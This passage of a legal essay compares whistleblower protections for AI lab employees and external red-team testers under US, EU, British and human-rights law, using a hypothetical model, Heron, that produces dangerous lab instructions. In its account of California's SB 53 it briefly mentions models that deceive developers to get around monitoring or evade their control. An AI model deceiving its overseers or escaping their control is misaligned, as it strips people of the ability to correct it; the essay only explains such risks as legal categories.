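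It is less certain whether Labenz would have won a case. The European Court of Human Rights looks at a person's actual working relationship rather than their job title, so an unpaid tester isn't automatically excluded. But it protects whistleblowers partly because they depend on the organisation for their living, and Labenz had his own company. OpenAI only ended his access to the project, a mild penalty compared with dismissal. A judge could think he was right to speak and still find that OpenAI hadn't violated his rights.

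The Sora artists have a weak public-interest case for opening the tool, which added almost nothing to their complaint about unpaid work and risked harm that they couldn't control. Their open letter is easier to defend. In a 2022 Latvian case, a trade union representative had signed a letter about the working conditions of air traffic controllers. The European Court of Human Rights decided that this wasn't whistleblowing, because the letter represented the members' economic interests, but it still found a violation of the right to freedom of association. The artists weren't a union, so the comparison isn't exact, but people can have a right to protest about their pay without uncovering any wrongdoing.

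Axios was justified in publishing its November 2026 report, though its sources have to be judged separately. The possibility that companies can't control their own models is extremely serious, the article contained no working prompts or design secrets, and Mills had more than two dozen sources to compare. The claim that executives would put profits first is weaker, since it was mostly a fear about what they might do.

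We can't judge the sources as a group, because we don't know what each of them saw, whom they had already told, or why they talked. A researcher who ran the containment tests, reported the results and got no answer would have a good defence under *Guja*. Someone who had only heard about the tests from a colleague would be closer to the Portuguese officer who lost his case in Strasbourg in 2016 after accusing his commander, based on a rumour, of misusing public money.

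## What does United States law protect?

An American engineer can lose her job for a disclosure that clearly serves the public interest, because American courts don't apply anything like the Strasbourg criteria to private employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and the federal laws for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An engineer at Larkfield therefore needs a law that covers her, what she knows and the person she tells.

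### What a discloser risks

If she can't find one, Larkfield's quickest response is to dismiss her. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Larkfield could also sue her for breaking her NDA, or for misappropriating a trade secret under state law or the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A court can increase the trade-secret damages if she acted wilfully and maliciously.

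A trade-secret claim over a failed safety test would be weaker than one over Heron's training recipe. The failure rate might help a rival a little, but Larkfield mainly wants to hide it from customers, and avoiding embarrassment isn't obviously the kind of commercial value that the law protects. The contract claim doesn't have this problem, because an NDA can cover the failure rate even if it has no value to a rival.

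### Limits on NDAs and trade-secret claims

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is immune from federal and state trade-secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity isn't limited to employees, so it could also cover an external tester such as Ines and the staff of an evaluator organisation.

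However, she must suspect a violation of law, so the exception doesn't clearly fit an engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful launch. It doesn't cover journalists, prevent a dismissal or mention claims for breach of contract. Her employer may also still sue her. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee took documents from the office and said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts let the company's claim proceed because it couldn't yet tell what the documents contained or how he planned to use them.

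Securities law restricts the contracts themselves. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 makes it illegal to impede someone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce an NDA. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule applies whether or not the agreement kept anyone from reporting. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements went to the SEC because of this rule. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, Monolith Resources, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

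The rule would help a Larkfield engineer only if the test result mattered to investors. If Larkfield had told them that Heron passed every safety test, a result of 9 failures in 20 attempts would be evidence of a possible securities violation. If it had told them nothing about safety, she would struggle to connect the result to a violation.

Judges can also refuse to enforce an NDA if the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing the contract. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), an oil case similar to red-teaming, the owners of a well hired a company to survey it and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the company told the neighbour. The owners sued the company for breach of contract and lost, because the appeals court wouldn't enforce a promise to conceal what might be the theft of oil.

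Ines could use this argument if her tests revealed a crime, but it would be much weaker if Larkfield were only being reckless. She would also need to be careful about what she took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee copied about eleven gigabytes of company data to support a fraud claim, and an appeals court held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. A tester has a better case if she sends a regulator one relevant page rather than the whole test archive.

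Retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence is a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But Gitau and colleagues note that the law wouldn't cover retaliation for a report to Congress or an attorney general.

### Why a newspaper may be free to publish

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected a radio host, Fred Vopper, from a claim for damages after he broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. During a pay dispute in Pennsylvania, an unknown person had recorded two teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off front porches. Somebody left the tape in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who passed it to Vopper. The Court ruled for Vopper because he had played no part in the recording, he had obtained the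 tape lawfully, and its subject was a matter of public concern.

By the same reasoning, a newspaper that received Larkfield's "fix after launch" memo could probably publish it, even if the engineer who sent it was breaking her contract. The newspaper's right to publish wouldn't protect the engineer. Larkfield could sue her over the story, though not the newspaper, because only she had promised Larkfield secrecy. The newspaper's position would be much worse if its reporter had helped her break into a locked folder.

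The majority in *Bartnicki* expressly left open whether the law could punish someone for publishing trade secrets. Two of its six justices emphasised the threat of violence in the call, so their reasoning would apply better to a warning that Heron could help someone kill people than to a story about Heron's training data.

The law might give less protection to publishing the wording of a dangerous prompt than to revealing that the prompt exists. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), California's highest court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent a judge from barring the publication of secret code for unlocking encrypted DVDs. People could debate encryption without seeing the code, just as they could debate Heron's safety without seeing the role-play prompt.

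### Whom California's SB 53 covers

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, to address dangers that might not break any law. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Other companies have probably qualified since then by training newer models, but an employee would need to check whether hers has.

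The strongest protections are for "covered employees". The Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, a theft of a model's weights that causes harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. An employee who tests Heron for biological risks would almost certainly be covered. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of a safety team. An engineer who came across Heron's results while repairing the billing system would have a weak claim.

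Contractors and the staff of outside evaluators aren't covered. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that he is really an employee. Ines could hardly make that argument after nine days.

It's less clear whether the law protects former staff, since the definition refers only to "an employee". Larkfield may not make a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, so an engineer could argue that this applies to an exit agreement she signs on her last day. It's harder to predict whether the law would still protect her if she made the report a year later.

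### What they may report, and to whom

To be protected under the main section, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

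- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to crimes such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

This is a strange test to give an employee who has just seen an alarming result. She needn't prove that a catastrophe would happen, but she might reasonably have no idea whether a flaw would hurt 40 people or 400. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a human wouldn't count either, however large. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can get elsewhere in a similar form, so Larkfield could argue that Heron's laboratory instructions were already in a textbook.

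She doesn't have to estimate casualties if she reports a violation of law. An older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations to a government agency or to someone at work who can investigate. SB 53 made this law much more useful by giving developers new legal duties, because employees can report breaches of them. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also follow their published safety frameworks and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them.

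If Larkfield advertised thirty days of outside testing for bioweapon risks but allowed only nine, even an engineer who repairs the billing system could report the claim to the state attorney general as possibly misleading. The protection for this kind of report may be easier to use than the protection for reporting catastrophic risks.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency. It also doesn't let covered employees report catastrophic risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. Any employee can, however, report a violation of law to that office. The attorney general has no clear mandate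 to act on a danger that breaks no law.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers and violations internally. The company must update the reporting employee monthly and share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. Such a rule might have helped the poorly informed OpenAI director whom Labenz contacted, although Labenz couldn't have used the channel.

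The channel's anonymity is not guaranteed. LawAI expects that companies could often identify who sent a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she meets the stricter "reasonable cause" standard. Someone who honestly but carelessly misread a test log could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if Larkfield dismissed her.

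If an employee does have a claim, the rules of evidence help her. She must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. Larkfield must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This would matter a great deal in a dispute like Ryan Beiermeister's, in which OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for dismissing her. (Whether her own objections would have qualified under SB 53 is another matter.)

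A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues out of reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal. If the employee wins, the court can make the developer pay her legal fees. The state's fine is a much weaker deterrent because it is limited to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large".

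### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier AI developers. An employee who reports a breach of either law can seek protection under her state's general whistleblower law, whether or not these laws add protections of their own.

New York's general law is broader than California's in two ways that LawAI considers especially important for AI. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. The employee must usually try to tell her employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. If Ines had tested Heron for a company in New York, she might have had legal protection, unavailable in California, for reporting it to the authorities.

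Since 2025, Illinois's general law has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. It doesn't cover true independent contractors, so it probably wouldn't protect an expert who worked for Larkfield for nine days.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill would make some of these differences between states less important. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the authority to deal with the problem.

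The bill protects reports about "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't require a danger to more than 50 people.

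The bill would probably have protected Leopold Aschenbrenner for his memo to OpenAI's board members about weak security, because the memo described a security vulnerability and the board presumably had the authority to act on it. It wouldn't have protected him for sharing a different document with outside researchers, and a court would still have had to decide whether the memo or the sharing led to his dismissal.

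Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's whistleblower programme.

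No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. If Ines told a member of Congress about Heron, Larkfield couldn't use her NDA to defeat a retaliation claim. But the bill wouldn't stop Larkfield from putting the restriction in her contract, and a tester who read only the contract might never learn that she was free to report.

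### Proposed amendments and likely objections

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to close this gap with a ban like Rule 21F-17 on contracts that discourage protected reports. They also want to remove the requirement that a company "failed to appropriately respond" to a danger. Under that requirement, a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that her employer had handled it badly. In Heron's case, Larkfield could argue that "fix after launch" was an appropriate response. The requirement does protect a company that was already properly repairing a danger it had found, but the company needs that protection less when the worker only told a regulator in confidence.

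Another amendment would cover anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The bill currently defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Developers don't pay METR or its staff, so the bill wouldn't protect them from a developer's retaliation. A related proposal would protect people who report violations of state AI laws. Without it, an employee who reported only a breach of SB 53 might have no federal claim.

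Gitau and colleagues also worry that double pay may undercompensate engineers if courts don't count equity. They cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, of which 44% to 57% is equity. The law on compensation for unvested equity is unsettled. If half of an engineer's pay was equity and a court ignored it, doubling her lost salary would give her only what she would have earned anyway. They propose naming equity in the bill.

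Other amendments would give workers on visas temporary permission to stay, and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer could show otherwise. Companies that retaliated could face fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and individuals could go to prison. A company with revenue of $20 billion could owe $200 million for one dismissal. Companies would take a fine that large seriously, but it is a heavy penalty to base on a judgement about why a manager dismissed somebody. The proposals for equity and visas seem easier to defend because they address harm to the worker.

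The boldest amendment would protect a worker's disclosure to the public if earlier reports had failed, if she reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. It would not protect public disclosure of classified information. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. A developer could object that the last condition is too easy to meet, since many employees reasonably fear retaliation. It could also object that the amendment doesn't exclude working prompts. Requiring the worker to disclose no more than necessary would answer the second objection.

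### The attempt to pass the bill

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

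In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but one senator can stop it by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. Many other bills, including one on children's online safety, failed this way in the Senate's last week before the election campaign. Grassley's attempt evidently failed too, since Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

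It's unclear who objected or why. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, but this doesn't show what happened to Grassley's bill. A failed request for unanimous consent is also weak evidence of how many senators would vote against a bill.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. The whistleblower amendment could therefore still become law as part of that bill. If neither version becomes law before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill. Democrats will then control both houses, which won't necessarily hurt a bill with three Democrats among its original sponsors.

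Other federal legislation could affect insiders indirectly by overriding state AI laws. A bill that overrode state laws stricter than its own rules could remove some of the duties that employees in California can now report companies for violating. Representative Lori Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to override only state AI laws less strict than its own rules.

### One test result, four disclosures

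Suppose Larkfield is a large frontier developer in California. Its unreleased model, Heron, has written usable laboratory instructions for a dangerous virus in 9 of 20 attempts, and Larkfield still plans to launch it on 3 March without fixing the problem. Ruth, who assesses biological risks for Larkfield, reports this to California's attorney general and later tells a journalist. Ines, now a paid external tester, reports the same result to the attorney general. Tomas, who works for the evaluator organisation Tarnside, tells a member of Congress. None of them reveals the prompt that produced the instructions.

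| Disclosure | Likely protection in December 2026 | Under the federal bill as introduced | What courts haven't settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth to the attorney general | Strong, under SB 53 | Probably strong | Whether 9 out of 20 is reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe |
| Ines to the attorney general | Weak: no SB 53 protection, though trade-secret immunity may apply | Probably strong, as an independent contractor | Whether public policy would defeat a red-teaming NDA |
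| Tomas to Congress | Weak: no SB 53 protection, though trade-secret immunity may apply | Protected from Tarnside but not from Larkfield | Whether section 1102.5 protects him from Tarnside when he reports another company to Congress |
| Ruth to a journalist | Little or none, though the newspaper is probably safe | None | Whether *Bartnicki* covers test results that are trade secrets |

Ruth's report to the attorney general is her safest disclosure, but Larkfield could still argue that the instructions were already public or that the danger was too small. She should also report any misleading statement about Heron's safety, because protection for reporting one doesn't depend on the number of possible victims. If Larkfield sued her over the report instead of dismissing her, she could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation.

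Ines has much less protection if she tells the same office the same thing. The trade-secret immunity would help if she suspected a violation of law, but Larkfield could still stop giving her work. The federal bill would forbid that if a state attorney general's office counts as a "law enforcement agency", which it presumably does.

The federal bill would stop Tarnside from dismissing Tomas, because it forbids retaliation by any employer, not just the company that the worker reports. But Larkfield doesn't employ Tomas, so it could end his access, or Tarnside's, without violating the bill. Tarnside would then have a financial reason to discourage its staff from talking to Congress, even though it couldn't punish them for doing so.

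The order of Ruth's disclosures could decide her case. Suppose she writes to the attorney general on 12 February and talks to the journalist on 1 March, and Larkfield dismisses her on 5 March. She would argue that her report contributed to her dismissal, and Larkfield would reply that it dismisses anyone who leaks to the press. If Larkfield could prove this by clear and convincing evidence, she would probably lose. If she had waited for the attorney general instead, she would have kept her protection, but Heron might have launched before anyone acted.

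## What do European and British law protect?

If Ruth worked for Larkfield in Paris, she wouldn't necessarily lose legal protection by talking to a journalist. European Union law protects some disclosures to the public, overrides contracts that forbid them, and covers many outsiders whom SB 53 leaves out. Its main weakness is that it protects only disclosures about breaches of EU law, and an alarming test result may not involve one.

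### Who the Whistleblower Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into national law. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. Former staff and job applicants can also qualify.

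Ines would therefore qualify whether or not Larkfield paid her, and so would a contract worker who had signed only with a staffing vendor. A hobbyist testing Heron from an ordinary account probably wouldn't, because the Directive requires a work-related setting in which the person could suffer retaliation.

Tomas, who works for Tarnside, could report a breach at Larkfield because he deals with Larkfield through his job. The Directive also extends its protection, where relevant, to the organisation that a whistleblower works for. Larkfield therefore couldn't lawfully end Tarnside's access to punish it for his report, though the American bill would allow Larkfield to do so.

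A "breach" includes conduct that violates EU rules or defeats their purpose. The rules must concern one of the listed areas, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection or network security. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within these areas. She may report a reasonable suspicion about a future breach if it is "very likely to occur".

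### From an internal report to a newspaper

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must open it to their workers and may open it to contractors and volunteers. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to tell the whistleblower how it is responding.

She can report directly to a public authority without first using this channel, whereas under *Guja* an employee may have to justify bypassing her employer. Member states should still encourage internal reports where they are likely to work and carry no risk of retaliation. If she reports to an authority, it must normally give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

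Article 15 protects a disclosure to the public if she meets any one of these conditions:

- she has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time
- she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage
- she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence

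The deadlines are too long for most AI launches. If Ruth reported Heron's flaw to an authority on 10 February, the authority could take until about 10 May to respond, nearly ten weeks after the launch. To go public before 3 March, she would need to meet one of the other conditions. She would have a good case for irreversible damage, since nobody can take back Heron's laboratory instructions from a user who has copied them.

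Article 15 doesn't apply where a country has its own rules protecting people who give information directly to the press. Sweden's constitution contains such rules, though they mainly protect people in the public sector.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Under Article 21, a person who follows these rules has not violated any restriction on disclosure, as long as she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She can use this as a defence if her employer sues her for breaking an NDA, revealing a trade secret or infringing copyright. Article 21 doesn't excuse a crime she committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

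Under the necessity requirement, Ruth would have a much stronger claim to protection for disclosing the "fix after launch" memo than for disclosing the role-play prompt. She needs the memo to show that Larkfield knew about the flaw, but she does not need the wording of the prompt.

If Ruth shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, a court must presume that the detriment was retaliation, and Larkfield has to prove that it had good grounds for it. Under Article 24, no agreement can waive these rights, including an arbitration agreement.

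Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive contains a separate exception. Courts must reject a trade-secret claim against someone who was exercising freedom of expression, or who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct is broader than a breach of EU law, so the exception could cover disclosures about a reckless but lawful launch. But it defeats only the trade-secret claim, so Larkfield could still sue Ruth for breaking her NDA, and she would need another defence.

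### What the AI Act adds

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection began on 2 August 2026. Before then, a report about AI was protected only if it also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many of the Act's other dates a few days earlier. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that Article 87 kept its wording and start date. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. The delay makes little difference to Heron,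 because the separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

Article 2(8) is a much bigger problem for red teamers, because it excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Heron's 9 dangerous answers in 20 attempts are therefore not an infringement by themselves. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons. If Larkfield is about to launch Heron in the EU with a known flaw it hasn't fixed, Ruth can argue that an infringement is very likely to occur. A launch date and a memo would support that argument better than the test score alone.

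Ruth's argument would be weak if Larkfield launched Heron only in the United States, and weaker still if it cancelled the release and kept using the model internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the Act's application to internal use as an open question. The Act does cover AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use in the Union", so she would have a better case if Larkfield's Paris office used Heron than if only its Californian staff did.

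National law can fill some of these gaps. France's main whistleblower law, amended in 2022, also protects people who reveal a threat or harm to the general interest, in good faith and without direct payment, so an engineer in France might not need to identify an infringement. Germany's 2023 law instead covers crimes, certain regulatory offences and breaches of particular rules, and an engineer in Berlin would have to fit Heron's flaw into one of these categories.

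### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people "professionally connected" to a provider. They can write anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. eucrim lists contractors among the eligible users, which should include paid external testers. An unpaid tester has a reasonable claim to be professionally connected too.

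Anyone can use a separate complaints tool, but they must give their name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes that these tools cover only matters the AI Office enforces and don't replace national authorities.

The Whistleblower Directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as people who report to a national authority. The AI Office can do more with such a report than California's attorney general could do with a warning about a danger that breaks no law. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, and ask the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw the model. It's less clear how far these powers apply before a model is released.

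An engineer in San Francisco could presumably send a report through the same tool. But if Larkfield dismissed her for it, the Directive would be of little use in a Californian court, so her anonymity would be her main protection.

### The voluntary Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act binds all of them if they offer models in the EU.

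In the safety chapter, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models before launch. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find suitable evaluators. They also promise to give the AI Office any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

After launch, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against them for testing it or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

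The Code gives staff weaker protection. Its examples of a "healthy risk culture" include reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who tell the authorities about systemic risks. This covers a broader subject than the Directive, because a systemic risk needn't involve a breach of law. But employees can't enforce these examples of good practice as rights. If Ruth reported only that Larkfield had ignored the Code, she would still need to connect this to an infringement of the Act.

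### Britain's whistleblowing law

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive and relies on an older law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 inserted its whistleblowing rules into the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, the question in *Chesterton*, and that it tends to show one of these things:

- a crime
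- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to anyone's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

The failure may occur abroad, and it need not have happened yet if it is likely to. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not. A worker who sees only a 2% chance that Heron contributes to an attack could still meet this test, because she needs to believe only that people will probably be in danger, even if they probably won't come to harm. She could reasonably argue that releasing Heron's laboratory instructions to millions of users puts people in danger even if nobody follows them.

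British law protects a much narrower group of people than the Directive does. A "worker" is an employee or someone who has contracted to do work personally for another party that isn't her client or customer. The Act adds some others, such as agency workers and certain trainees, but not volunteers in general. Ines might qualify if Larkfield paid her for nine days of testing, unless a tribunal decided that she ran her own consultancy and Larkfield was its customer.

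Judges have sometimes interpreted the definition broadly. In *MacLennan v British Psychological Society* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided that a lower tribunal was wrong to dismiss an unpaid charity trustee's claim without properly considering his right to free expression, and sent the case back to be decided again. A trustee has continuing legal responsibilities that a red teamer lacks, so the case helps unpaid testers only a little.

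A worker can report to her employer fairly easily. To report to a "prescribed person", such as the Health and Safety Executive or a member of Parliament, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that person's remit.

The conditions for telling a newspaper are stricter. She must believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have already reported much the same information to her employer or a prescribed person, unless she reasonably expects retaliation for doing so. She can also skip this step if there is no suitable prescribed person and she reasonably fears that her employer will hide or destroy the evidence, or if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A model that helps people make biological weapons might well meet that description.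 Unlike the Directive, the Act doesn't set a three-month wait.

Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void so far as it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The agreement otherwise still applies, so Ruth could give a regulator the memo but couldn't sell Heron's training recipe. The section doesn't cover a contract between an evaluator organisation and a developer, so in Britain Tarnside couldn't use its contract with Tomas to stop him from making a protected disclosure, but Larkfield could still try to enforce its contract with Tarnside.

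Parliament's latest reforms barely affect AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 explicitly added sexual harassment to the subjects that workers can report, with effect from April 2026. It also bans agreements that stop workers from discussing harassment or discrimination, but the ban needed further regulations before it could take effect. Campaigners wanted an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but Parliament had not created one by the end of 2025.

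### Two testers and one newspaper story

Suppose Camille in Paris and Owen in London are unpaid experts who test Heron for Larkfield, a company based in California. Both sign an NDA governed by California law. On 10 February they report that Heron wrote usable laboratory instructions in 9 of 20 attempts, and Larkfield replies that it will fix the flaw after the worldwide launch on 3 March. On 1 March each gives a newspaper the failure rate and Larkfield's reply, but not the prompt. Larkfield ends their access and threatens to sue.

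| Question | Camille in Paris | Owen in London |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover an unpaid tester? | Likely, as a volunteer | Doubtful, as he probably isn't a "worker" |
| Does it cover the subject? | Likely, given the planned EU launch and France's broader law | Likely, as a danger to health or safety, if he is a worker |
| Does it allow disclosure to a newspaper? | Doubtful, as she hadn't told an authority and must show an imminent danger or that a report would have been futile or risky | Likely, if he is a worker, as he told Larkfield first |
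| Would a local court set aside the NDA? | Likely, if she meets the conditions above | Doubtful, as section 43J probably doesn't apply |
| Would a Californian court protect the disclosure? | Little or no protection | Little or no protection |

Camille is in a stronger position. No agreement can waive her rights under the Directive, so a French court would probably be reluctant to let Larkfield escape it by choosing California law. However, the Directive doesn't specifically address contracts governed by foreign law. If Larkfield sued in California instead, she would have to rely mainly on the American argument that enforcing the NDA would be against public policy. Larkfield would need a French court's help to collect money from her in France under a Californian judgment.

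If Larkfield had paid Owen and he counted as a worker, section 43J would void the relevant part of the NDA, and the choice of California law wouldn't by itself remove his British rights. As a volunteer, he would have to rely on the general English defence that publishing confidential information was in the public interest.

That defence has worked for test results before. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees had given the Daily Express internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a police breathalyser. The Court of Appeal lifted an injunction against publication even though the manufacturer had done nothing wrong, because an inaccurate device could lead to wrongful convictions. Heron's failure rate raises a similar concern about a product the public will have to rely on. But English judges also take NDAs seriously. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the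 Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations of misconduct covered by NDAs. Larkfield could therefore try to block Owen's story as well as sue him, which would be much harder in the United States after *Bartnicki*.

Both testers would have been safer if they had used the AI Office's tool on 10 February. Camille would have had the Directive's protection without having to prove an imminent danger. Owen could have used the tool to report Heron's planned European launch anonymously, but if Larkfield had identified him, he would have had to seek protection under British law.

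## When is it right to break a promise of confidentiality?

The law doesn't settle whether a tester ought to speak. She may have a legal right to disclose a flaw that the company is already fixing, even though disclosing it would only do harm. She may also be right to speak where no law protects her, as Ines might be in California. Philosophers have argued about this since around 1980, mostly with engineers and government officials in mind. They disagree about both when breaking the promise is justified and what justifies it.

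We can apply their accounts to Ines's case. Since she reported the flaw on 10 February, she has asked Larkfield twice what it will do about it and has received only thanks. It is now 24 February, Heron launches on 3 March, and she believes Larkfield has ignored her. She doesn't know about the "fix after launch" memo. She is thinking of giving a newspaper the failure rate (9 of 20 attempts) and the dates, but not the prompt.

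### Harm, complicity, accusation and office

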